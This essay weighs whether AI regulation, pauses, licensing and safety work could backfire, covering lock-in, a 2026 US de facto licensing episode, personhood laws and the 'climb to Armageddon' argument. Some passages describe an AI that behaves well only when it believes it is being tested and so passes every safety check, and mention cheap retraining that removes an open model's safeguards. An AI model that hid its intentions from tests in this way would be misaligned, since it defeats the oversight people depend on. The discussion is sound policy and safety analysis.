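A future could also contain far less good than it might have. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but he expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk to survival would raise the chance of surviving by 20 percentage points, which would add 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

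He and his co-author Fin Moorhouse call a future that achieves at least 90% of the best feasible value a eutopia. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defends the view that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of that value. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, society could miss most of the value or even end up in a dystopia, often in subtle ways. But a narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet powered flight is common because people aimed for it.

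These essays don't by themselves show that a rule could be worse than none. MacAskill's model multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future if humanity survives. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* defines failure to survive as anything that fixes the value of the future near zero, so U is about zero in this model. If every surviving future has at least slightly positive value, a rule that makes survival more likely always does some good. Even a small fraction of the best feasible value may be a lot. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing such a future as barren, since even our world without its pain might achieve only a tiny part of what is possible.

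But the threshold also falls when V is lower. Suppose a typical good future is worth 0.1 rather than 1, a bad one is worth −1 and a takeover is still worth zero. The threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/11, the same as when V was 1 and S was 10, because the formula depends only on the ratios between the values. With D = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the rule now causes a loss of 0.012.

MacAskill says that the series is generally about improving good futures rather than avoiding ones that are worse than nothing, though he takes those seriously. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes how groups with different values might threaten to create what others most want to prevent. If they carried out some of those threats, the future could lose much of its value or become worse than nothing. One reviewer, in *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures*, calls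 the central argument surprisingly robust but complains of excessive speculation about how the future will go. That complaint applies at least as strongly to any estimate of S.

### How moral views fill in the formula

Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering equal weight, so they may put V and S at similar sizes, which gives a threshold near one half when U is zero. But they also have to count the welfare of an AI and its digital helpers, so they can't assume that human extinction would eliminate everything of value. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik imagines an AI that kills humanity, then explores mathematics and settles the galaxy with a vast population of helpers, all pursuing what matters to them. If these minds fared well, a takeover would have positive value and U would be negative. With V = 1, S = 1 and U = −0.5, the threshold falls to 25%.

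On a strict suffering-focused view, happiness adds no value, so even an excellent future has V = 0. A rule then does harm whenever q is greater than U/S. If a takeover would involve no suffering, any chance of a bad surviving future makes the rule harmful. If a takeover would involve half as much suffering as a bad surviving future, the threshold is 50%. Even a good surviving future would probably contain some suffering, which would lower the threshold.

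Giving more weight to suffering doesn't always make extinction look much better, because it can raise U as well as S. If V = 1, S = 1 and U = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Counting suffering ten times as much raises S to 10 and U to 5, which lowers the threshold only to about 55%. If U were zero, the same change would lower it from 50% to 9%. How much suffering an uncontrolled AI would cause therefore matters a great deal to people who put suffering first.

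Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that it is good to make people happier but not to create additional happy people. They remove most of V, because nearly everyone in a long future is someone who would otherwise never have existed. Extinction is still bad on these views because of the people it would kill. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* gives the example of 7.6 billion premature deaths, the world population when it was written. Those deaths belong in U.

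These views differ in what they imply about S. Some hold that future people don't count at all if they would not otherwise exist. A bad surviving future then counts only for what it does to people alive now, and the rule does harm only if many of them would be better off dead. Others hold that creating a happy person is neutral but creating a miserable one is bad. S may then be astronomical, while V is close to zero and U is limited to the harm done to people alive now and to any miserable minds the AI creates. If the AI creates none, and a bad future is a thousand times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive now, the rule does harm once q is above one in a thousand.

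Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* discusses recent arguments that humanity's existence has value beyond how well future lives go. Such a value would make a good surviving future better and a bad one less bad. If it is worth 1 in the example with S = 10, the threshold doubles from 1/11 to 2/11. The rule still does harm at q = 0.2, which is just above the new threshold.

### Could survivors correct the mistake?

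Extinction is permanent, but people living in a bad future might still improve it. They would know more than today's legislators and might have better values. MacAskill relies on a similar hope. He thinks the priority is to reach "viatopia", his term for a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely and society can find its own way to a near-best future, without anyone deciding now what that future should contain.

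The benefit can be large. In the example with S = 10, suppose survivors turn a share c of the bad futures into good ones before much harm occurs. The effective value of q is then 0.2 × (1 − c), and the rule does good on balance if c is above about 55%.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz nevertheless think this benefit is fairly small. They consider one correction, a decision by future people not to colonise space if doing so would be bad. Those people would have to recognise the danger, care more about it than about the profits of expansion, and cooperate well enough that no group set out anyway. A little progress on each of these wouldn't be enough. In their model, the value of the future could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.9 to 0.9, and the option to hold back added only 0.07.

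Also, people with good enough values to give up settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly well. Most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious rulers, who wouldn't choose to give it up. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a collection of quotations with commentary, makes this point.

Suppose that in the example, half of the bad futures have a value of −1 and half have a value of −19, so the average is still −10. If survivors corrected a random half of the bad futures, the expected loss from the rule would shrink from 0.12 to 0.01. If they corrected only the milder half, the expected loss would still be 0.10, because all the worst futures would remain.

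DiGiovanni still does not recommend making extinction more likely. He argues that this would discredit the effort to reduce suffering, betray the trust of people with other values and perhaps bring about other catastrophes. He favors improving the futures in which humanity survives, as does the option-value collection. For a law on AI, that would mean lowering q, for example by ensuring that whoever gains power over AI in an emergency can also lose it.

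## Rules that become permanent

Most bad laws do limited harm because a later government can repeal them. A bad AI law could be harder to repeal if it helps decide who controls a technology that can keep its owners in power. Licences might leave a few firms or the state in control of powerful AI. A pause might never end, or a law might permanently set the legal status of AI systems before anyone knows whether they can suffer.

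### What permanence requires

Very few things in politics are permanent. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about an even chance of lasting 70 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. For an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime's yearly chance of falling would have to be about 7 in 10 million. No human government has come near that, because rulers die, their successors want different things, officials disobey and rivals invade.

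Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove these causes of change. An institution could train AI systems to understand its goals in detail and store identical copies of them in many places, with error-correcting codes to repair any damage. When a new question came up, it could restart the originals and ask them, whereas judges today have to guess what the drafters of an old constitution would have thought. AI officials wouldn't age, and the institution could replace any that had drifted from the originals. Such an institution might pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, perhaps even trillions.

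This claim is about what would be technically possible. Such lock-in requires alignment to succeed, because developers have to be able to give AI the goals they intend. The institution also has to be strong enough to defeat any challenger, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. An AI law leads to permanent rule only if it helps to put aligned AGI and overwhelming power in the same hands. A law that merely makes some firms richer, or is hard to repeal, falls well short of that.

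### Licences and the firms that hold them

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* includes a story about how a licensing law might start the process. The law forbids anyone without a licence to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation. Until then, people used open-source models, which anyone can download, study and change. All the useful ones are over the limit, so everyone has to buy access to AI from a few large companies, whose profits double. Eventually three companies make more than half of everything manufactured in the United States by value. They also hand out food, keep the peace and more or less tell the government what to do.

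The wrong people might get the licences. In another story, researchers who want to run a harmless experiment on how AI models work keep failing to get permission for the computing power. Defence contractors and the biggest AI companies get it easily, because they have long-standing relationships with the government and the forms suit their kind of request.

A law like this could plausibly increase concentration, but some concentration would happen anyway. One of 1a3orn's characters complains that AI already rewarded people with capital by turning capital into labour, and that the law made this much worse. If training costs keep rising, or if the leading company can use its AI to improve the next one faster than its rivals can, a few firms might dominate even without licensing. The law's effect depends on how well open models would otherwise have competed. In the story, open models could match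 the big models on narrow tasks but were far less general, so they might not have held the big companies back for long.

Market power also isn't lock-in while a government can still tax a company, break it up or cancel its licence. The irreversible step in the story comes when the companies take over policing and policy. A licensing law could make that step less likely if it let regulators see what the companies were building and stop them, but more likely if the licence holders captured the regulator first.

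### Governments that control AI

The state itself could end up with the only strong AI. Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) set off a long argument about this on LessWrong. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that people who consider an AI catastrophe very likely tend to want very strong regulation. He thought regulation strong enough to satisfy them had a significant chance, which he didn't quantify, of causing an existential catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies.

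Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked which serious proposals Ngo had in mind, and said that some kinds of AI regulation would make totalitarianism less likely. At minimum, he would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody can run a secret AGI project. They would also have to publish their reasons for thinking their systems are safe. These rules would hinder a company that planned to seize power, or a government that planned to do so through a company.

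Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal is a single United Nations project for all AGI research, in which a diverse group of countries would vote on each major training run. This might prevent any one country from taking control, but the project would closely resemble the institution described in *AGI and Lock-in*, because the major powers would back it and it would have no outside rival. Its voting rules would matter a great deal, since a faction that gained control of the project might never lose it.

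A commenter called Rudi C suggested that people who push for totalitarianism have never lived under it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, replied that he arguably had and that his parents definitely had. He thinks AGI itself makes totalitarianism more likely, and he supports a pause partly because it would give people more time to work out how to avoid that. Rudi C expected a selective pause, in which centralised powers would keep developing AI in secret. Kokotajlo agreed that the policies then under discussion, which relied on tests and safeguards, ran a high risk of sparing the large companies that most needed to pause. He left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned about this. He and Rudi C disagreed about whether a better law could avoid that outcome.

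The argument became less hypothetical early in 2026. The US defence department had demanded that Anthropic, a leading AI company, remove its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department declared the company a "supply chain risk". Robert Wiblin, who has long called for government oversight of AI, notes that the label had previously applied only to foreign adversaries. Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Microsoft supported the legal challenge to the label.

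In *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel says he thinks the department had every right to stop buying from Anthropic, but not to threaten the rest of its business. Based on that dispute, he expects any regulator built around terms like "catastrophic risk" to become "a fully loaded bazooka" for a future leader who wants more power. Officials could call a model manipulative for criticising the government's tariffs, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with surveillance.

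Patel also explains why government control of AI would be more dangerous than control of most technologies. Governments can already collect far more information than their staff can read, and AI removes that limit. He assumes that the United States has 100 million security cameras and that an AI model analyzes one frame from each every ten seconds. At 1,000 tokens (the small units of data that models process) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, the analysis would cost about $30 billion a year. If the price falls tenfold every year, as he expects, the annual cost would be about $30 million after three years.

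But the government didn't need an AI law to put pressure on Anthropic. By Patel's own account, it relied on a 2018 provision meant to keep parts made by the Chinese company Huawei out of military equipment, and threatened to use a 1950s law meant to keep steel mills running during the Korean War. Declining to regulate AI would leave both in place. Patel answers that officials would find a regulator built for AI even more tempting to use. That seems right for a law with broad, vague terms, but a narrow law that courts could enforce might constrain officials more than it helped them. Patel wants laws against specific harmful uses, such as cyberattacks, and limits on how the government can use AI. He doesn't know how to design a wider system that a government wouldn't be tempted to abuse.

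He also expects many companies to stay competitive, and says this is the crux of his disagreement with people who want the government to take over. If only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, he would find it unacceptable for it to be a private company. Competition wouldn't prevent mass surveillance, though. He expects open-source models to match today's best within about a year, after which a government could use one without any company's permission.

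### The American case in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on advanced AI and security. According to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. It called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. It did not authorise any mandatory licensing, as one clause made explicit.

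Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. Mythos had alarmed officials in April with its ability to find ways into computer systems. Lee (2026) recounts in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the big question was whether the government was singling out Anthropic or had a new policy for the whole industry. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said that the government had asked it to. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July. A week later the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch its model broadly.

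Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to enforce its request for information about the framework. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether companies could share their models with other governments.

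Conner gives two hypothetical examples of abuse. The administration could treat the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" and give it the latest models before an election, while refusing them to the Democrats. Or it could delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that either happened, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But under a secret system, outsiders would find it hard to tell legitimate decisions from abuse.

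The order's critics disagree about what is wrong with it. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks it contains the basis for a workable system but should have made the framework mandatory. A law passed by Congress could address both complaints. Conner wants a law that would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, should include free-speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

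This episode is good evidence that a government can become the gatekeeper for advanced AI within a few weeks, but much weaker evidence that such control becomes permanent. The restriction on Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, and a later president could revoke the order with a signature. However, the practice of asking for approval has outlasted the restriction that started it, and a later president might prefer to keep it. All of this happened without a licensing law, so a country that avoids regulating AI for fear of government control may get that control anyway, with fewer safeguards.

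### Pauses that don't end

A temporary halt to AI development could also become permanent if a government passed an indefinite ban, kept extending a short one, or set safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them. Matthew Barnett, who also took part in the debate under Tabarrok's essay, is open to a one-year pause if the benefits are large enough, but he opposes very strong controls, partly because of the danger of totalitarianism.

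Temporary measures have sometimes become lasting ones. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for three months. By the summer its parliament had voted to phase out nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023. But Germany had already planned a phase-out before the accident and had only recently postponed it. Other pauses ended. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, and the US government's pause on funding certain research that could make viruses more dangerous lasted from 2014 to 2017.

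An AI pause might be closer to the German case because of the condition for ending it. Dickens, for example, wants a ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. If an AI could hide its intentions during every test, no test result would amount to proof, and the ban could last for decades. The overhang would grow in the meantime, so lifting the ban would look more dangerous each year. People who wanted to protect their jobs, or who disliked AI, would also have reasons to keep the ban.

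A long pause would also become harder to enforce. Suppose an international agreement made computer chips ten times as expensive. The cost of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, and at that rate computing would return to its old price in about seven to ten years. Training methods also improve, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If training methods for advanced AI improved at the same rate, the two trends together would cancel the price rise in about two years.

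The agreement could slow both trends by restricting chip design and AI research, but enforcing that might require governments to monitor laboratories, data centres and eventually private computers worldwide. A country that broke the agreement might become enormously rich, so the incentive to break it would be much stronger than the incentive to be a tax haven. Whoever ran the enforcement system would have great power, and starting one while many democracies were weakening would be especially risky.

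This is a serious objection to a pause that lasts for generations. Governments might build a global police state to maintain it, but they might instead find that level of enforcement unacceptable and let the pause lapse. The second outcome seems more likely to me than most versions of the objection imply, since few governments would accept foreign inspectors in private homes to prevent something that could make them rich.

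 A lapsed pause would bring back the problems of an overhang, but it wouldn't lock anything in.

A genuine pause would also prevent the development of AGI, the technology that makes extreme lock-in possible. Without it, the officials enforcing the pause would still grow old, quarrel and face rebellions. One commenter in the same debate repeated a claim that the Soviet Union would not have collapsed with the computers of 2020, but had seen no detailed argument for it. Wei Dai called the claim pure speculation, and pointed out that China still runs a market economy and that nobody seems to be attempting ambitious central planning with modern computers. *AGI and Lock-in* offers a detailed argument, but only about AGI. A pause is therefore most likely to become irreversible if the enforcers secretly keep developing AI for themselves, or if some other disaster destroys humanity during the pause.

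How much a fixed end date would sacrifice depends on how quickly the benefits of a pause arrive. Kokotajlo guesses that a one-year pause right around the time of AGI would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett points out that about 0.7% of people die each year. If AGI would otherwise have saved them, a one-year pause has to improve the chance of a good outcome by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. On these figures, the nine extra years would together add only as much benefit as the first, so they would be worthwhile only if the first year improved the odds by more than about 6.3 points (nine times 0.7). Kokotajlo thinks the first year would improve the odds by at least ten points, while Barnett doubts that most interventions could have so large an effect. Any risk that the longer pause would become permanent also counts against it.

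### Laws on what AI systems are

Some American states have passed laws on the status of AI systems that could make it harder to protect digital minds later. Idaho has denied legal personhood to AI since 2022. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognise personhood in AI and in other entities, including bodies of water, plants, the weather and nonhuman animals. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient, meaning unable to feel anything.

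These laws sensibly keep responsibility for harm with people and firms. A legal person can own property, sign contracts and be sued, so if an AI were one, a company might try to blame it for harm the company caused. Denying AI systems personhood doesn't settle whether they deserve protection. Legal personhood doesn't require feelings, since corporations have it, and cruelty laws protect many animals without it. Utah could therefore forbid people to torment a digital mind without repealing its law.

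The Ohio bill is a better example of the danger, because it would write an answer to an open scientific question into law. If researchers later found good evidence that some AI systems suffer, the state would already have rejected the main reason for protecting them. An ordinary majority could still repeal the law, but repeal would become much harder if companies came to depend on billions of digital workers, because the companies could lobby to keep the law and the workers could not vote or sue. The rule would be practically irreversible only if a dominant institution like the one *AGI and Lock-in* describes adopted it and built AI officials that could never reconsider it. State laws fall far short of that, though they might influence what such an institution assumed.

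Wrongly granting AI systems rights could be harder to undo than wrongly denying them. If a state gave AI systems property and votes, and they turned out to feel nothing, they could still use their votes to defend their rights. An AI that could copy itself a million times might soon outvote everyone else. A legislature that isn't sure whether AI systems can feel could deny them personhood for now, forbid treatment that would be cruel if they could suffer, and require a review of the evidence every few years.

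### How often governments give powers back

A handful of famous cases is too few to reliably estimate how often rules are reversed, but there is some systematic evidence on emergencies. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The emergency powers may not have caused all of this increase, because the crises that lead to them can also damage democracy. The finding also doesn't show how often democracy later recovered.

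Expiry dates help less when the person who holds the power can extend it. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Requiring the legislature to vote on an extension is a stronger but incomplete safeguard. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the remaining two, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in 2020.

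Ordinary regulation can also end, even when it is well established, but this can take decades. The United States repealed its constitutional ban on alcohol after less than 14 years. It abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled air fares and routes, in 1985 after 47 years, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had regulated railways, in 1995 after 108 years. If AGI arrives within 20 years, a system that takes 47 years to abolish could still be in place when AGI gives its controllers the means to make it permanent.

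Public reporting could help people notice that danger while they can still act on it. Dean Ball, a former White House official, is sceptical of most early AI regulation. But in *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, he supports transparency requirements and whistleblower protections because he thinks they help in almost any future. Both give outsiders information without giving a regulator the power to decide who may build AI. For rules that grant that power, an expiry date is most useful if it falls well before anyone expects AGI and renewal requires the consent of people who don't control the technology.

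## Safety measures that postpone failure until AI is stronger

Even a rule that a later government could easily repeal may do harm if it delays an accident until AI is more powerful, because the accident may then be worse. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) use this idea to make a general argument against AI safety work. They assume that AI threatens humanity's existence. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in July 2025.

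### The doomed rock climber

In their example, a climber four feet above the ground asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The onlooker is certain that she will fall before finishing the climb. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because it would help her get higher without preventing the fall, which might then kill her.

Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

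1. Certain Failure: a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety than if we don't.
4. Common Decency: if we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that nobody should provide AI safety. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think other definitions would work too.

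Getting Worse and Comparison are claims about averages, so the argument requires only that later failures be worse on average. There might be both spikes and pillows on the ground below the climber, and a fall from high up could end on a pillow. Likewise, a powerful AI might help people build better protection against its own failures.

Most safety measures, unlike chalk, don't lead to worse failures later. Sterile instruments don't make later surgery more dangerous, and locked doors don't help anyone develop more effective ways to burgle. Cappelen and colleagues admit that aviation is less clear, since maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aeroplanes and deadlier crashes, but argue that the benefits of mass air travel obviously outweigh an occasional crash.

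### Optimism and mitigation

An optimist rejects Certain Failure and has to think that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Thinking that safety work will make disasters rarer isn't enough, because according to the argument, the danger grows during the longer wait for the next disaster. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve fast enough.

"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" describes three obstacles to keeping AI safe. The first is bottlenecking. Every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a switch that cuts the power, and there is a limit to how reliable these can become. The second is the perfection barrier. Safety needs precision that damage doesn't, and hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard may be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. The third, equilibrium fluctuation,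 answers the hope that AI itself will keep safety level with danger. Even if the two are evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes be ahead. If Superman and Lex Luthor both keep getting stronger, the first day Luthor has the advantage will be a disaster, and the later it comes, the worse it will be.

Bottlenecking is less of a problem if a system has several independent safeguards. Three such checks that each miss one dangerous model in ten would together miss only one in a thousand. But an AI that behaves well only when it believes people are testing it might pass all three, and the combined miss rate could then be close to one in ten. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how far different safety techniques fail under the same conditions. The three reasons make failure likely over a long period, but not certain.

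Mitigation means limiting the damage when a failure happens, as a safety net would for the climber. A mitigator rejects Getting Worse. Cappelen and colleagues reply that damage is hard to undo. Anyone can throw a stone into a pond, but cancelling the ripples would take very fine control, and some harms, such as deaths, can't be reversed at all. They add that mitigation can do harm by making the time of failure less predictable. Suppose the harm from a failure equals the square of the number of years before it happens. A failure in exactly five years does 25 units of harm. If the failure is equally likely to happen now or in ten years, the average wait is still five years, but the average harm is 50 units.

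This effect is much weaker if harm grows more slowly. At 10% a year, the same change raises the average by only about 13%. Cappelen and colleagues also concede that some measures both prevent failure and limit its harm. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall, and she could grab them to slow herself if she did. They accept that the handles could be a great idea even if she ends up falling from higher up.

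### Which premise does holism deny?

Holists think it is a mistake to look at a single failure. Some expect people to learn more from a bad failure than from a mild one. Others expect the benefits of AI to outweigh even a catastrophe. Still others believe a catastrophe will happen whatever anyone does, and want to save as many people as possible before it comes.

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the last view with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Nobody can protect the town or the city, but someone could save the village. Saving it would make the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but it is still plainly the right thing to do.

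Cappelen and colleagues classify holism as a challenge to Comparison, but by their definition, holists agree that safety measures will make the first failure worse. The classification doesn't fit the terrorist example either. Saving the village does make the first attack larger, so the equivalent of Comparison is true there. Getting Worse is false, because the size of the first attack is a poor guide to how many people die in total. In a footnote, they spell out Getting Worse as the claim that ranking actions by the expected height of the fall gives the same order as ranking them by how badly things are expected to go, and the terrorist example is a counterexample to that claim.

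Holists and mitigators reject the same premise for different reasons. Mitigators think a stronger AI's failure needn't do more damage, while holists think the damage from the first failure is only part of what matters. Proof that safety work postpones failure would refute someone who denied Comparison, but it wouldn't settle the dispute with holists, who can accept it and still favour the safety work.

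### Counting the first failure or all of them

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a failure today would kill 10,000 people, that the harm from a failure grows continuously at a rate *g* of 10% a year, and that failures arrive at random at an average rate of *k* a year. The probability density of the first failure at time *t* is *k*e^(−*kt*), and the harm at that time is e^(*gt*) times what it would be today. Multiplying the two and adding up over all future times gives the expected harm at the first failure, in units of the harm today:

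k / (k − g), provided that k is greater than g

When *k* is 0.4 (four failures every ten years), the expected harm is 1.33, or about 13,300 deaths. A safety measure that cuts *k* to 0.2 doubles the average wait for the first failure from two and a half years to five, but raises the expected harm to 2, or 20,000 deaths. The chance that the first failure is at least ten times as bad as one today rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If only the first failure counts, the measure does harm, as Cappelen and colleagues argue.

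If the measure also has a chance *c* of preventing failure for good, the expected harm is 2 × (1 − *c*). The measure breaks even at *c* = 1/3, or if it makes every failure a third less harmful, as the mitigator hopes. AI might also do good during the extra two and a half years, and it would make up for the 6,700 additional deaths if it saved more than about 2,700 lives a year.

An optimist can also point out that the measure would reduce expected harm if safety improved fast enough. For example, if the failure rate started at 0.2 and then fell continuously at 20% a year, there would be a 37% chance that no failure ever happened. Expected harm would be 1.08, less than without the measure, because the failure rate would fall faster than the harm grew. Bottlenecking amounts to the claim that the failure rate can't keep falling like this.

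The result is very different if more failures can follow the first. Over 20 years, a failure rate of 0.4 per year leads to an average of eight failures and 256,000 deaths, while a rate of 0.2 leads to four failures and 128,000 deaths. Each failure kills 32,000 people on average in both cases, so halving the failure rate halves the expected deaths. Total deaths over the period are then a better measure of safety than deaths in the next failure, as they are in aviation.

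Some holists expect people to learn from failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety is harmful for one climb, the same reasoning makes it harmful for every later climb. But safety also makes failures rarer, so it can reduce total harm even if it makes each failure worse. Suppose every failure sets AI back to today's level, so that each climb starts from the ground. Expected harm per year is then the failure rate multiplied by the expected harm per failure. Cutting the failure rate from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers expected harm per year from 0.53 to 0.40, but cutting the rate further to 0.12 raises expected harm to 0.72. Their reply is therefore right only for some levels of safety.

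Harm can't really grow forever, and people might eventually find a permanent solution to the danger. If the danger lasts for 20 years, the expected harm in that period is as follows, again in units of the harm from a failure today:

| Failures per year | First failure only | All failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.33 | 25.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.73 | 12.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 1.72 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.6 |

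If only the first failure counts, moderate safety is worse than little safety, and very good safety is better than either. Starting from a failure rate of 0.4, safety measures improve the outcome only once they cut the rate to about 0.03. This is the pattern expected from the argument against partial regulation, but moderate safety is no longer worse than little safety when all failures count.

Cappelen and colleagues have trouble defining failure so that it is both certain to happen and produces the dip. An accident that kills 10,000 people may well be close to certain in the long run, but humanity would survive and could have more such accidents, so there is no reason to count only the first. Failure would happen only once if it meant an accident that kills everyone, but few people can be certain that such an accident will happen. Cappelen and colleagues say that complete confidence in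 an AI Armageddon is implausible, since a superintelligent AI might ignore us.

Two of them, Cappelen and Hawthorne, also wrote a companion paper, *AI Survival Stories*, with the philosopher Simon Goldstein. It describes four main ways humanity could survive AI: technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or we can reliably detect and disable any system that tries. If each of these has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that AI destroys humanity is about 6%. A journal published several replies in December 2025. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that the paper doesn't show that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they meant only to make successful alignment look less likely,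 not to prove that it will fail.

### When safety makes AI more powerful

Chalk delays the climber's fall, but it also lets her climb. If safety work likewise speeds up AI progress, the argument no longer needs the assumption that only the first failure matters. Suppose, in the example, that halving the failure rate to 0.2 makes AI so much more attractive to customers that harm grows at 15% a year instead of 10%. The expected harm at the first failure rises to 4. Over 20 years, the total harm from all failures is 25.4, almost the same as the 25.6 without any safety measure. If harm grew any faster, the measure would increase even the total harm, which is what the holist counts.

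There is some reason to think safety work has had this effect. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method that began as alignment research. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, another reply to *AI Survival Stories*, Sterri and Skjelbred write that such techniques have arguably been crucial to making AI reliably useful and therefore commercially successful.

The effect probably depends on which problems the safety work solves. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai separates problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand from those that are obscure to them. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI with an unsolved problem they can see, but they may well release one whose problems they can't see. Solving a visible problem can therefore bring forward the release of a system that still has hidden ones. Dai concludes that making hidden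 problems visible is more important than solving problems of either kind.

Many safety laws would require companies to solve visible problems. A government might require a model to pass tests for offensive language, obvious errors and dangerous advice before release. A company that passes can sell the model and put the profits into a stronger one, as with the cleaning robot in *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk*. If the tests can't detect a model that hides its intentions, the law has made customers more confident without reducing the most important danger. A law that funded independent researchers to look for undiscovered faults, and required companies to publish them, would be much less likely to just postpone failure until AI is stronger.

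*ASI existential risk* reaches a similar conclusion, though Nielsen worries less about AI escaping control than about the power it would give people, including the few who want to kill everyone. In their hands, an obedient AI can be as dangerous as a disobedient one. Safeguards help only while they stay in place, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an open model to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. If Nielsen is right, much alignment work speeds up AI progress and does little to prevent this kind of misuse.

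However, developers may not need safety measures to keep advancing. When the climbing argument appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter observed that people seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising alignment methods. If companies would release strong models with known faults to keep up with competitors, a law that makes them fix those faults would do little to speed up progress. It might even slow progress, since testing takes time and money. In that case, the rule lowers the failure rate without raising the growth rate, so the outcome in the example is better with the rule than without it, unless only one failure ever occurs.

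### Halts and ceilings

Another commenter in the same discussion, who had only skimmed the paper, made what I think is the best objection to using it against regulation. The main safety proposal of people such as Yudkowsky is to pause or halt AI development, which is more like telling a climber to stop where she is than giving her chalk. If a law caps AI at a certain level and the cap holds, no failure can involve an AI above that level. Comparison is then false, because AI would be less powerful at its first failure than it might have been without the law.

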